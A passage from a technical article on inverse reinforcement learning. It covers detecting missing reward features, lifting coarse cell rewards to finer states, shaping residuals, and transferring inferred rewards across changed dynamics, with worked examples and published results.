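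The learner can't calculate this score without knowing φ_H, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no practical way of solving the full problem. The score also depends on units, so multiplying the walker's measure of wetness by 10 would multiply the error by 100, even though she cares about the puddle as much as before. Even a good reconstruction doesn't ensure a correct reward, since a robot that knows about the notches in the earlier gridworlds can still misread a person who doesn't know about them.

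### Poor explanations as a sign of a missing feature

A learner can look for a missing feature by asking how well its best reward explains the behaviour. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, make the probability of a trajectory proportional to

exp(−β × θ·Φ),

where Φ contains the trajectory's feature totals and θ contains their weights in the cost. A large β means that the person reliably chooses low-cost trajectories, and β = 0 means that she chooses at random. Doubling θ has the same effect as doubling β, so they fix the length of θ at 1. The robot then estimates θ and β together. If β is low for every θ, none of the available costs explains the behaviour, and the robot can stop and ask for help.

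In their examples, a robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considers three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| Demonstration | Inferred weights | Confidence β |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and perfect, keeping the cup near the table | Correct | Highest available |
| By a person, with the same aim | Correct, but less certain | Moderately high |
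| Simulated and perfect, keeping the cup away from a person's body | Spread over all possibilities | Lowest available |

The robot rated the perfect demonstration in the last row as more random than the person's imperfect one because its features did not include distance from the person. Bobu and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 12 people. When the people aimed to avoid the laptop, a single good demonstration gave a high β for the correct weights. Using all the demonstrations lowered β slightly because some were less accurate.

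When a person pushes the robot to correct it, the robot can estimate its confidence, β, from wasted effort. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squared sizes of the actual and smallest pushes. For a push with a squared size of 25, β is 24 times as high if the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 24 than if it has a squared size of 1. A lot of apparently wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something other than those features.

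This method can fail to detect a missing feature that usually changes with a known one. For example, if the person always sits beside the laptop, the laptop feature can explain why the demonstrator keeps the cup away from both. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it can choose from many rewards. The robot may then need many varied demonstrations to detect the missing feature, enough that no single reward explains them all.

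The problem is worse when the reward has a separate value for every cell and action, because such a reward can fit the action frequencies in each cell perfectly for almost any choice of cells. Only other data, such as the demonstrator's position or history, can then show the learner that the cells omit something she acts on.

### Is the feature missing, or in the wrong place?

A robot may know a feature but fail to recognise it in a new setting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned to avoid the area around a laptop without learning that the laptop was the reason. If someone moves the laptop, the robot avoids the old place and ignores the new one. Similarly, a reward attached to the bench's grid cell stays with that cell when the bench moves.

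When no current feature explains a person's correction, the method checks which objects have moved. It shifts the robot's original and corrected paths back to where the object used to be and recalculates the confidence for each feature there. If a feature now explains the correction, the robot moves that feature along with the object. If none does, the robot asks for demonstrations to learn a new feature.

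The test used a simulated seven-joint robot arm, a laptop, a vase and one learned feature for each object. After the laptop moved, a correction near its new position left both feature totals at zero. When the paths were shifted back to the laptop's old position, the correction lowered the laptop feature's total from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature's total stayed at zero, so the robot identified the laptop feature as the one to move.

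This demonstrates the calculation in one favourable case, so it gives no error rate. The method assumes that people correct one feature at a time, and someone has to tune the threshold for high confidence in advance. Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell whether low confidence comes from the features or from a wrong model of how people choose.

### Asking for the demonstrations that are missing

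The learner's features can include one that the demonstrations provide too little evidence about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations. If someone carefully keeps a cup 40 centimetres from a laptop, the distance will vary little. If it varies a lot, they may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

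Their model gives each feature an attention level βᵢ and a reward weight θᵢ. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the demonstrations, so a weight of 2 with half the attention looks the same as a weight of 1 with full attention. To separate the two, the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. It then sets βᵢ high for the new demonstrations and low for the original ones.

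The method decides how much variation is suspicious by simulating demonstrators who pay attention to each feature and demonstrators who don't. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task. The method can therefore find neglected features only among those someone listed. It also has little evidence about a feature that the setting keeps nearly constant whether or not the demonstrator cares about it.

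In simulation, a seven-joint arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. Simulated demonstrators first gave 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five targeted ones. Over five repetitions of each test, when the initial demonstrations ignored one feature, asking about the features the method picked recovered better rewards than asking about random features, but the advantage varied when they ignored two. Ignoring the cup's height above the table did little harm, because demonstrations that attended to the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

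Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. The table shows the average change in the quality of the trajectories selected using the learned reward, as a share of the difference in quality between the worst and best test trajectories.

| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
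| Showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Most of this difference came from how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When all three conditions received the targeted weighting, they no longer differed significantly. Without that weighting, the result when the robot named the feature was −0.017, as poor as in the other conditions. The explanation did change what people did, since they mostly reported concentrating on the named feature. But it did not significantly reduce their workload, and as many people preferred the demonstration of the robot's path as preferred the explanation. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test how well the detection step works with people.

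Some preferences are hard to express as named features. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask people to rank videos of a robot and use the rankings to adjust how its vision system represents images. The reward measures how closely the robot's behaviour matches preferred behaviour in that representation. In tasks such as picking up a bag of crisps without crushing it, the researchers report needing a fifth as much human preference data. This approach can recover a distinction nobody named, if the camera captures it.

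### False alarms

Position within a cell can predict the walker's action even when her preference is the same throughout, because noise can vary with position. Suppose she prefers left by 2 everywhere in the cell, but one half is so crowded that her entropy weight doubles there. She turns left 88 per cent of the time in the quiet half and 73 per cent in the crowded half. In a one-step choice, noise of this kind can bring the frequencies closer to 50 per cent but cannot reverse which action is more common, so it cannot explain her turning left 88 per cent of the time in one half and 12 per cent in the other.

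Repeating the same situation helps separate noise from a missing feature. A noisy demonstrator will make different choices across repetitions, while one who responds to an unrecorded detail will choose consistently as long as that detail stays the same.

Habit can look like a hidden position, because if the walker tends to repeat her last turn, earlier turns will predict later ones even in a cell where her preferences are uniform. The learner can check by having her arrive on the north side of the fountain just after a right turn. She will usually turn left there if position explains her behaviour, and right again if habit does. When fine states are available, the learner can instead control for position and check whether her last turn still predicts the next one.

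Pooling data from several demonstrators can make both the position test and the history test fail. Suppose one walker prefers left by 2 everywhere, another prefers right by 2, and the learner pools equal numbers of their turns. A left turn then follows 79 per cent of left turns but 21 per cent of right turns, because the earlier turn is evidence of who is walking. If the first walker makes four fifths of the visits to the north half and one fifth of those to the south, 73 per cent of the pooled turns in the north are left turns, compared with 27 per cent in the south. Splitting the cell would mistake a difference between people for a difference between places. Testing each walker separately avoids this mistake. If the learner does not know who made each trajectory, it can fit a model with several types of demonstrator.

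### From symptom to repair

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The most common action differs between parts of a cell, for the same demonstrator | The cell merges different preferences | Split the cell |
| The same action is most common throughout the cell, but by different margins | Preferences or noise vary with position | Collect repeated choices, then split the cell or model the noise |
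| The same action leads to different cells from different parts of a cell | The transitions are not lumpable | Split the cell |
| Earlier cells predict the action, but not once the learner accounts for fine position | The cell hides the demonstrator's position | Split the cell |
| Earlier actions predict the next one even at the same fine position | Habit, an errand or changing knowledge | Model the demonstrator |
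| A test fails on pooled data but passes for each person | Demonstrators have different preferences | Fit a separate reward for each person |
| Behaviour is consistent, but no available reward explains it | A feature is missing | Add a feature |
| Explanations become poor after an object moves | The feature is tied to the object's old position | Move the feature with the object |
| A listed feature varies widely between demonstrations | Indifference or lack of attention | Collect demonstrations that target the feature |
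| An action is too rare to test | Too little data | Collect data on that action, or keep the states separate |

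## Carrying a coarse reward to finer states

Once the learner has repaired its cells as far as the data allow, it has a reward with one value for each cell and action. To predict a sidestep or plan an exact route, it needs a reward on fine states. Lifting gives each fine state its cell's reward. However, two coarse rewards that fit the cell record equally well can produce very different behaviour after lifting.

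### What the lifted reward should reproduce

The goal may be to give every fine state the action frequencies of its cell, π̄(a|φ(s)), or to match the demonstrator's own frequencies in each fine state. These goals coincide only if her action frequencies are the same in every state within a cell.

A learner that only has to copy the action frequencies in each cell doesn't need a reward. It can lift the coarse policy to the finer states and follow it. The loss bounds of Abel and colleagues cover this case. A reward is useful when the learner has to add a new term, such as a penalty for a new obstacle, or compare routes that the cells do not distinguish.

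One coarse reward, log π̄(a|c), always reproduces the cell's action frequencies when it is carried to the fine states. The reward identity gives this reward when V = 0. A value function of zero also satisfies the soft value equation on the fine states, because the action probabilities in each cell add up to 1 and log 1 = 0. The walker therefore takes each action with probability π̄(a|φ(s)), whatever the fine transitions are.

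### The residual left by shaping

Any other choice of V gives a coarse reward that fits the cells just as well:

r̂(c,a) = log π̄(a|c) + V(c) − γE[V(next cell)|c,a].

The expectation here uses the coarse transitions, whereas potential shaping on fine states would use the transitions from the particular fine state s. Lifting r̂ therefore gives

log π̄(a|φ(s)) + V(φ(s)) − γE[V(next cell)|s,a] + residual(s,a),

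where

residual(s,a) = γ(E[V(next cell)|s,a] − E[V(next cell)|cell,a]).

Without the residual, this expression is log π̄ plus a shaping term on fine states, so it produces the cell's frequencies. Any change in behaviour after lifting therefore comes from the residual.

The residual is zero for every V exactly when the transitions are lumpable. If they are, every fine state in a cell has the same chance of moving to each cell, so the two expectations agree. For the converse, let V be 1 in one cell and 0 in the others. The residual is then γ times the difference between a fine state's chance of entering that cell and the average chance among the fine states grouped with it. If this is zero for every target cell, fine states in the same cell must have the same chance of entering each cell, so the transitions are lumpable.

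If the transitions are not lumpable, the learner cannot find the residual from the coarse model. The residual for each action averages to zero over a cell under the weights the learner used for the transitions. But its effects on behaviour do not cancel, because a soft-optimal walker does not respond linearly to rewards.

### A gate and a fence

In an invented example, a cell contains two spots, one facing an open gate and the other a fence. Stepping forward at the gate takes the walker to a lawn, where she stays forever. Stepping forward at the fence or standing still at either spot leaves her where she is. She steps forward half the time at both spots. The learner gives the two spots equal weight, and γ is 0.9.

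In the coarse model, a step forward has a ½ chance of reaching the lawn. Suppose the learner considers V = 0 everywhere, and also V = 10 on the lawn and 0 in the cell:

| | Reward with V(lawn) = 0 | Reward with V(lawn) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward | −0.69 | −5.19 |
| Stand still | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Each step on the lawn | 0 | 1 |

In the coarse model, both rewards predict that she steps forward half the time. After lifting, the left-hand reward still predicts this at both the gate and the fence, while the right-hand reward predicts 67 per cent at the gate and 1 per cent at the fence.

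The right-hand reward subtracts 4.5 for stepping forward, which is the discounted value of a ½ chance of reaching a lawn worth 10. This penalty is 4.5 too small at the gate, where she is certain to reach the lawn, and 4.5 too large at the fence, where she never reaches it. These errors are the residuals. The change is smaller at the gate because she can stand still now and walk through later, so she loses little by waiting. At the fence, waiting gives her no such chance, so the two actions differ by the full 4.5.

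The size of the error depends on a number that the demonstrations cannot determine:

| V on the lawn | Steps forward at the gate | Steps forward at the fence |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 26% | 99% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 39% |
| 5 | 59% | 10% |
| 10 | 67% | 1% |

In general, a residual is at most

γ × ½ × (highest V − lowest V) × Σ |T(c′|s,a) − T̄(c′|c,a)|, summed over the cells c′,

where T(c′|s,a) is the chance of moving from the fine state s to cell c′. For stepping forward at either spot, the sum is 1, so the bound gives 4.5, which is exact.

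If no residual is larger than δ, no soft Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), and the log odds between two actions change by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and residuals up to 0.01, an even choice can shift to at most 55 to 45. For the gate and the fence, the limit on the change in log odds is 90, while the actual changes are 0.7 and 4.5. If the fine model is small enough to solve, comparing its policy with the cell's action frequencies gives a much better estimate.

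### Keeping the next cell in the reward

The residual arises because the learner averages too early. If the reward can also depend on where a step leads, the learner can write the shaped reward as log π̄(a|c) + V(c) − γV(c′). Stepping forward then has a reward of −9.69 if it leads to the lawn and −0.69 if it does not. The coarse model averages these to −5.19.

Skalse and colleagues call such a replacement S′-redistribution, a change of reward that preserves the expected reward of every state and action under given transitions. For example, a guaranteed payment of 5 has the same expected value as a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails, but only if the coin is fair. The coin is fair in the coarse model, but it always lands heads at the gate and tails at the fence, so the bet pays 10 at the gate and nothing at the fence.

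A learner that lifts the two separate numbers instead of their average has no residual, because each fine state then averages them with its own transitions. A learner that has only the averaged reward r̂(c,a) can solve the coarse model for the soft value function V, use V and the fine transitions to calculate the residuals, and subtract them. Both approaches require a model of where each action leads from each fine state.

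Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also shape fine states with coarse values, but they already know the reward and want an agent to learn faster. They solve a coarse version of the task and use each cell's value as a potential. Each step's shaping term uses the cell the agent actually enters, so over an infinite horizon the optimal policy stays the same, however crude the coarse model is.

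With a finite horizon, part of the shaping remains. After H steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to V(first cell) − γᴴV(last cell), and the last cell depends on what the walker did. With V = 10 on the lawn, ending there lowers her total by 1.2 after 20 steps and by 0.05 after 50. For non-negative rewards and potentials, Canonaco and colleagues show that the optimal policy survives if

H > log(g/(Φ + R_max/(1 − γ)))/log γ,

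where g is the gap in value between the best and second-best policies and Φ is the highest potential. If g is 0.1, Φ is 10, R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, the horizon must be at least 51 steps. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each walk removes the leftover term. In tasks with a goal, they also prove that shaping keeps the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the horizon.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) tested both shaping the reward with a lifted value function and shaping it on cells before lifting it, and notes that the second method is not guaranteed to preserve optimal policies. Three agents moved along a line from 0 to 1 and had to pick up a key near one end before going to a goal at the other. The cells were 0.05 wide. One agent used positions rounded to 0.01, another used positions rounded to 0.005, and the third used exact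 positions. Both shaped rewards greatly sped up learning for all three agents, which failed to learn with the original reward.

The lack of a guarantee therefore did no visible harm here, even though the transitions were far from lumpable. A step covered 0.065 to 0.085, so an agent's position within a cell determined whether it landed in the next cell or skipped it. But this was a lenient test of reward inference, because the agents only had to find a good route. A residual can badly distort action frequencies without changing which action is best.

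### A lifting theorem from reward design

The agent on the line also received rewards from a method that Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A teacher who knows the task designs a new reward that is quick to learn from and differs from zero in only a few states. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward must belong to a set of target policies. For large problems, Devidze applies the method to cells:

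1. Average the original reward and the transitions over each cell, with equal weights, and find the optimal coarse policies.
2. Design a coarse reward under which exactly these policies are optimal.
3. Lift the designed reward to fine states.

The theorem limits how much an agent loses, measured by the original reward, if it follows a policy that is optimal under the lifted one. Let ε_R be the largest difference in original reward between two fine states in a cell. Let ε_T be the largest difference in their transitions, added up over all destination cells. The loss is then at most

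2ε_R/(1 − γ)² + γε_T R_max/(2(1 − γ)³).

With γ = 0.9, both errors equal to 0.01 and R_max = 1, the reward term is 2 and the transition term is 4.5. The bound is 6.5, and the largest possible loss is 10 if rewards are non-negative. (The theorem also allows negative rewards, for which the largest possible loss is 20.)

Even this weak guarantee depends on a mistake in the proof. The last step multiplies an error in the Q-values by 2/(1 − γ), but the stated bound doubles only the reward term. Doubling the transition term too gives a bound of 11, which is more than the largest possible loss with non-negative rewards. With errors of 0.001 the corrected bound is 1.1, so the theorem is informative only when the fine states in each cell are almost identical.

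The theorem has a further condition, which keeps the lifted reward from favouring the wrong policy. The learner takes the coarse transition probabilities, spreads each one evenly over the fine states of the destination cell, and compares the result with the true fine transitions. The total difference may not exceed

(1 − γ)²ε_φ/(2γR_max),

where ε_φ is the smallest gap in the coarse model between the best action and a worse one. If ε_φ is 0.1, with γ and R_max as before, the limit is 0.0006. Standing still in a cell of two spots already gives a difference of at least 1, because the walker stays on one spot and the even spread puts half the probability on the other. The experiment on the line broke the condition too. Its limit was at most 0.0013, and the actual difference was about 0.9 or more at the edge of a cell.

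This condition is stricter than necessary. A lifted reward is constant on each cell, so the walker's exact landing spot matters only because it affects which cells she can reach from there. Comparing the probabilities of entering whole cells, with the same numerical limit, is therefore enough. Standing still then causes no difficulty, and lumpable transitions always satisfy this weaker condition.

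Someone who infers a reward usually cannot use the theorem, for several reasons:

- The teacher knows the original fine reward and can calculate ε_R. The learner would have to assume it.
- The teacher keeps the designed reward between −R_max and R_max, which limits the coarse values and therefore the residuals. In inference, V can be any function on the cells.
- The teacher makes the best coarse action win by a margin. A demonstrator who turns left 52 per cent of the time reveals a gap of only 0.08, which a residual of 0.1 can reverse.
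- The theorem concerns perfectly optimal agents and the reward they lose, so it does not limit errors in the action frequencies of a soft-optimal walker.
- The teacher weights the fine states equally, while the demonstrator's frequencies reflect how often she visited each one.

### Differences that lifting can and cannot restore

Transitions between the finer states can restore some of the differences that merging removed. In an earlier example, a left turn led to a bench only from the north side of a cell. The walker turned left 98 per cent of the time on the north side and 50 per cent on the south side, or 74 per cent overall. The table compares four coarse rewards, with the bench's value already discounted.

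| Value of reaching the bench | Extra reward for turning left | Left turns in the coarse model | Lifted, north side | Lifted, south side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 2.10 | 0 | 74% | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | −0.95 | 74% | 95% | 28% |
| 4 (true reward) | 0 | 88% | 98% | 50% |

The first three rewards fit the record exactly and differ only by shaping. The one without shaping gives the same prediction on both sides. The reward in the second row predicts the walker's real behaviour much more closely, because its residual reflects a real difference in where a left turn leads. A residual is therefore an error if the goal is to reproduce the cell's frequencies everywhere, but it can be an improvement if the goal is to reproduce the demonstrator's own frequencies.

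The true reward in the bottom row is constant on cells, so lifting it to the finer states reproduces her behaviour perfectly. But under that reward the coarse model predicts 88 per cent left turns, which doesn't match the record, so a learner that plans on cells rejects the reward.

Lifting cannot restore differences in reward within a cell. At the fountain, the walker's preference reverses between the north and south sides. She turns left 88 per cent of the time on one side and 12 per cent on the other, but the lifted reward predicts 69 per cent on both. No choice of V corrects this, because both turns end the walk from either side. Lifting likewise cannot restore the difference in reward due to a puddle inside a cell.

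### Choosing a remedy

If the learner has only a cell record and the goal is to reproduce the cell's frequencies, it should use the representative with the least shaping, which is log π̄(a|c) up to an additive constant. This reward leaves no residual and requires no fine transitions. However, it contains only the coarse policy, so it assigns no value to reaching the lawn or the bench, and it predicts the same frequencies even if an action's effects change.

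A learner with independent evidence about V, such as an action whose reward it knows, should keep that V. It can reproduce the cell's frequencies by shaping the fine states after lifting. It also needs the fine record to predict how she acts at different spots within a cell, because in the table for the bench, even the correct value of 4 can give poor predictions when the other rewards come from a coarse fit.

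When the fine record exists, the learner can refit the reward on fine states and use the coarse reward as a prior. One way is to maximise

log-likelihood of the fine choices − (λ/2) Σ (r(s,a) − r₀(φ(s),a))², summed over fine states and actions,

where r₀ is the coarse reward and λ sets how strongly the fit resists departures from it. At the fountain, it is simpler to apply the penalty directly to the preference for left. The coarse fit supplies a starting value of 0.80, and λ is 1. The table shows the refitted preference on the south side, where the true value is −2 and the walker turns left on 12 per cent of the recorded visits.

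| Recorded visits to the south side | Refitted preference for left | Predicted left turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 25 | −1.35 | 21% |
| 250 | −1.89 | 13% |

With 25 visits, the data reverse the sign of the preference. Where there are no visits, the coarse reward determines the answer, so the learner should remove unwanted shaping from it before using it as a prior. Otherwise, in the gate example, a prior with V = 10 on the lawn would predict that the walker almost never steps forward at an unvisited fence.

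Refitting every fine state can be too expensive, which is often why the learner merged states to begin with. It can instead refine the cells where lifting does the most damage:

1. Solve the coarse model for the V that belongs to the chosen reward.
2. Calculate the residual for each fine state and action, or for a random sample of them if there are too many.
3. Split the cells with large residuals, grouping together fine states from which each action leads to the same cells with similar probabilities.
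4. Estimate the action frequencies and transitions again for the new cells, refit the reward, and repeat.

Splitting the cell with the gate and the fence into its two spots makes its transitions lumpable, so every V lifts without a residual. If a courtyard has 100 cells of four squares each and only the six beside gates have large residuals, splitting just those six into single squares gives 118 cells, whereas splitting all 100 would give 400.

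The ranking of cells in this procedure depends on V. If V = 0, every residual is zero and the learner splits nothing. A learner that has not chosen V can rank cells by the differences in their transition probabilities, which determine the largest residual for any given range of V.

A cell can also have small residuals and still be unsound. The fountain cell merges opposite preferences, yet it has no residuals if both turns lead to the same places from either side. To find such cells, the learner has to test whether position within the cell predicts the action.

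## Moving a reward to new dynamics through shared coarse states

Refining the cells does not change the courtyard. If someone moves a gate or floods a path after the learner has recorded the walker, the same actions lead to different places, and a reward that fitted the old behaviour may predict the new behaviour badly. One proposed remedy is to record demonstrators under several dynamics and infer a single reward on coarse states that they all share.

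### Why one set of dynamics is not enough

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned from behaviour under one set of transitions isn't guaranteed to be good under any other. Even if the transitions differ in only one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be the maximum distance apart under the new transitions, which is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An invented example shows why a small change in dynamics is enough. A walker who jumps a stream lands safely 80 per cent of the time. A safe landing has reward x and a fall has reward −4x. The expected reward for jumping is 0.8x − 0.2 × 4x = 0, so her behaviour gives no information about x. After rain she lands safely 79 per cent of the time, and the expected reward becomes −0.05x, which is −50 if x is 1,000 and 50 if x is −1,000.

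Changing the discount factor has the same effect, unless the walker's actions don't affect where she goes. A shaping term built for γ = 0.9 subtracts 0.9 times the potential of the next state. For a walker with γ = 0.95, this term equals valid shaping plus an unwanted reward of 0.05 times the next state's potential.

Both examples do much damage only when the hidden rewards are very large. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) limits the size of the reward and lets it depend only on the state and action. It proves that, under these conditions, a reward learned from one demonstrator carries over approximately to sufficiently similar dynamics. The bound on the loss grows with the square of the largest distance between two candidate rewards, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the learner allows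 larger rewards.

### Two demonstrators with the same reward

Cao and colleagues showed that a second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics narrows the set of possible rewards. Any change to the reward that still fits both demonstrators' behavior must be potential shaping under both sets of transitions.

With n states, let P⁰ and P¹ be the two transition matrices, and let E be the matrix that copies each state's value to all of its actions. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when

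rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2n − 1.

In the two-room house, for example, if the learner also records the walker after the door out of A jams, the rank is 3, which is 2 × 2 − 1. The learner can then rule out the shaped reward from her behaviour at the jammed door.

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where the condition holds but the recovered reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The example has two states, a good one with a reward of 1 per step and a bad one with no reward. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, one action in the bad state raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. Because actions hardly matter in either environment, the demonstrator behaves almost randomly under both the true reward and its negative.

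For β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, she takes the worse action 49.8 per cent of the time, and under the reversed reward she would take it 50.2 per cent of the time. The learner would need about 97,000 recorded choices in that state to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The new environment gives her control. She can stay in the bad state or move to the good one, which she can never leave. Under the true reward she moves 79 per cent of the time at each opportunity, but under the reversed reward only 4 per cent. The reversed reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted value, including the entropy bonus, out of about 16.2. (The printed formula for the new transitions names the good state where these transitions need the bad one, and would give a loss of about 1.1.)

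### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The shaping terms for each environment form a flat subspace of the space of all rewards. Any two of these subspaces share the direction in which all rewards change by the same constant. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between them once that shared direction is set aside. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, its loss under any other dynamics is at most

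ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)),

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and the entropy bonus.

The angle depends only on the transitions and the discount factor, so an experimenter can compare possible environments before recording any demonstrations. The table does this for the two-room house with γ = 0.9. The last column compares the bounds, assuming that η and σ stay the same.

| Change to the house | θ₂ | Bound relative to the last row |
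|---|---|---|
| The door out of A jams one time in ten | 2° | 1,446 |
| The door out of A always jams | 32° | 5.7 |
| The doors out of both rooms always jam | 42° | 3.5 |
| "Stay" and "leave" swap effects | 84° | 1 |

Swapping the actions is the most informative change because it reverses what each action does in both rooms. But if the learner needs the reward in only one new environment, it may do better to observe a demonstrator in an environment similar to that one, even if the angle between the two training environments is then small. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also covers active selection of demonstrations for transfer.

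The bound is useful for ranking environments, but its absolute size is less helpful. For rewards between −1 and 1 and an equal chance of starting in either room, the published formula for the usual entropy bonus multiplies ε̂ by about 3 × 10¹⁸ even in the last row. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that such constants are large and describe the worst case.

They also tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent one square further. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learner used the recovered reward under a south wind and in still air with the actions relabelled. Stronger winds increased the angle between the two experts' dynamics, and the recovered reward became more accurate and more useful in the new environments.

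Merging states can create a false difference between environments. The two walkers on the gravel and mud, for example, had different coarse models only because they entered the cell at different points. They did not share a coarse reward either. A learner that compared only the coarse models would find a positive angle and might conclude that it had observed two kinds of dynamics. The learner should therefore calculate the angle on fine states, or on cells whose transitions are lumpable in both environments.

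### A shared code for several tasks

Sharing coarse states across environments can rule out rewards that work in only one of them. At the forked path, the learner inferred that the walker likes left turns, when she likes shade. If it also records her in a courtyard with the shade on the right, no single reward for left turns fits both records well. She chooses the shaded arm 86 per cent of the time in both courtyards, but the left-turn reward that best fits the two records together is zero, which predicts 50 per cent. A reward for shade fits both records and can still be used when the shade moves again.

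Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, try to learn such shared states automatically. Their method, TraIRL, replaces cells with codes, which are short lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each state. It has four parts:

1. A single encoder turns states from all source tasks into codes. Each task has its own decoder, which tries to reconstruct the original state from the code.
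2. A discriminator learns to give high scores to codes from expert trajectories and low scores to codes from the learner's own trajectories.
3. A separate reward function on the codes learns from the discriminator's scores.
4. The learner trains a policy for each source task with this reward, collects new trajectories and repeats the process.

In a new task, the learner keeps the encoder and the reward fixed and trains a policy from scratch. States with the same code receive the same reward, as states in the same cell would.

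Gui and Doshi argue that merging states can also make a reward identifiable. They use the decomposability condition of Fu and colleagues, which concerns rewards that depend only on the state. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the condition requires a chain of such links between every pair of states. In their example with states A, B and C, no state leads to A, so the condition fails. They say that it holds after they merge A and B into one state, Z.

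However, no behaviour could reveal the reward for A, because a walker who starts there receives it once, whatever she does next. Giving A and B the same code only assumes that their rewards are equal. The merge may not link Z and C either. If A leads to B, and B and C lead to each other, the merged problem alternates between Z and C after the first step, so they are linked only if the move from A to B counts as a way of staying in Z. TraIRL's training objective does not compare transitions between codes, so training does not ensure that the condition holds.

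### How well the shared code transferred

Gui and Doshi tested TraIRL on two simulated robots, Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. They trained it on pairs of tasks in which different legs were disabled, using 50 expert trajectories per task. They then used the learned reward to train policies in a new task and measured the policies' true return. They compared TraIRL with I2L and RIME, which are designed for changes in dynamics, and with AIRL-ME, which extends the method of Fu and colleagues to several environments.

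| Method | Half Cheetah, no legs disabled | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| AIRL-ME | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

TraIRL reached 91 per cent of the expert's return on Half Cheetah, compared with 70 per cent for I2L. Using two source tasks was important, because rewards learned from only one of the disabled Half Cheetahs led to lower returns of 3,159 and 3,352 in the same target task. In a larger Ant experiment with ten source tasks, TraIRL also had the highest return on all five new tasks.

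The advantage depends on settings that the source tasks could not have identified. One setting, the gradient penalty, limits how sharply the discriminator's scores can change between nearby codes:

| Gradient penalty | Return on the two source tasks | Return on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,646 and 4,602 | 3,228 |
| 5 | 4,499 and 4,314 | 3,989 |
| 10 | 4,404 and 4,359 | 5,835 |
| 100 | 173 and 156 | 150 |

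Choosing the penalty by performance on the source tasks would have led to a value of 1, which did worse on the new task than all three comparison methods. Another setting controls how strongly training pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution. Halving its chosen value gave 4,541 and multiplying it by 2.5 gave 4,548, both about the same as I2L. The accompanying text gives 4,746 for the chosen value, but the tables give 5,835.

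The codes alone do not explain the good transfer. When Gui and Doshi combined them with Fu and colleagues' method, the returns on the two Ant targets were 2,272 and 2,766, one below I2L's and one above. They attribute the good transfer to TraIRL's separate reward function, which they think captures the discriminator's main pattern and leaves out its quirks.

They also changed one state variable at a time and found that a forward velocity affected the codes most in both robots. Speed matters whichever legs work, so it is a sensible basis for a transferable running reward. But a reward based on speed is also easier to infer than a preference that depends on many features.

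In a harder test, a simulated robot arm learned from two source tasks, feeding a person who kept still and feeding a person who had tremors. It then had to scratch an itch. Gui and Doshi added a fixed bonus for reaching the new goal and gave the comparison methods the same bonus.

| Method | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| TraIRL | −20.13 | −3.82 |
| I2L | −19.55 | −10.07 |
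| Expert | | −1.18 |

The transferred reward was no better than I2L's without the bonus, but TraIRL did much better with it, so the learned reward seems to have helped the arm reach a goal someone else had specified. The bonus is not potential shaping, because it changes which policies are optimal. The result therefore supports transferring a general way of moving towards a target, but not the preference for a particular target.

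Gui and Doshi also report a clear failure. They trained TraIRL on two Ants whose leg 0 was disabled, then tested it on one where leg 0 was the only working leg. Its return was 152, compared with the expert's 1,655, and the other methods did about as badly. Adapting the encoder with one expert trajectory from the new task raised the return to 1,397.

### What the transfer theorem guarantees

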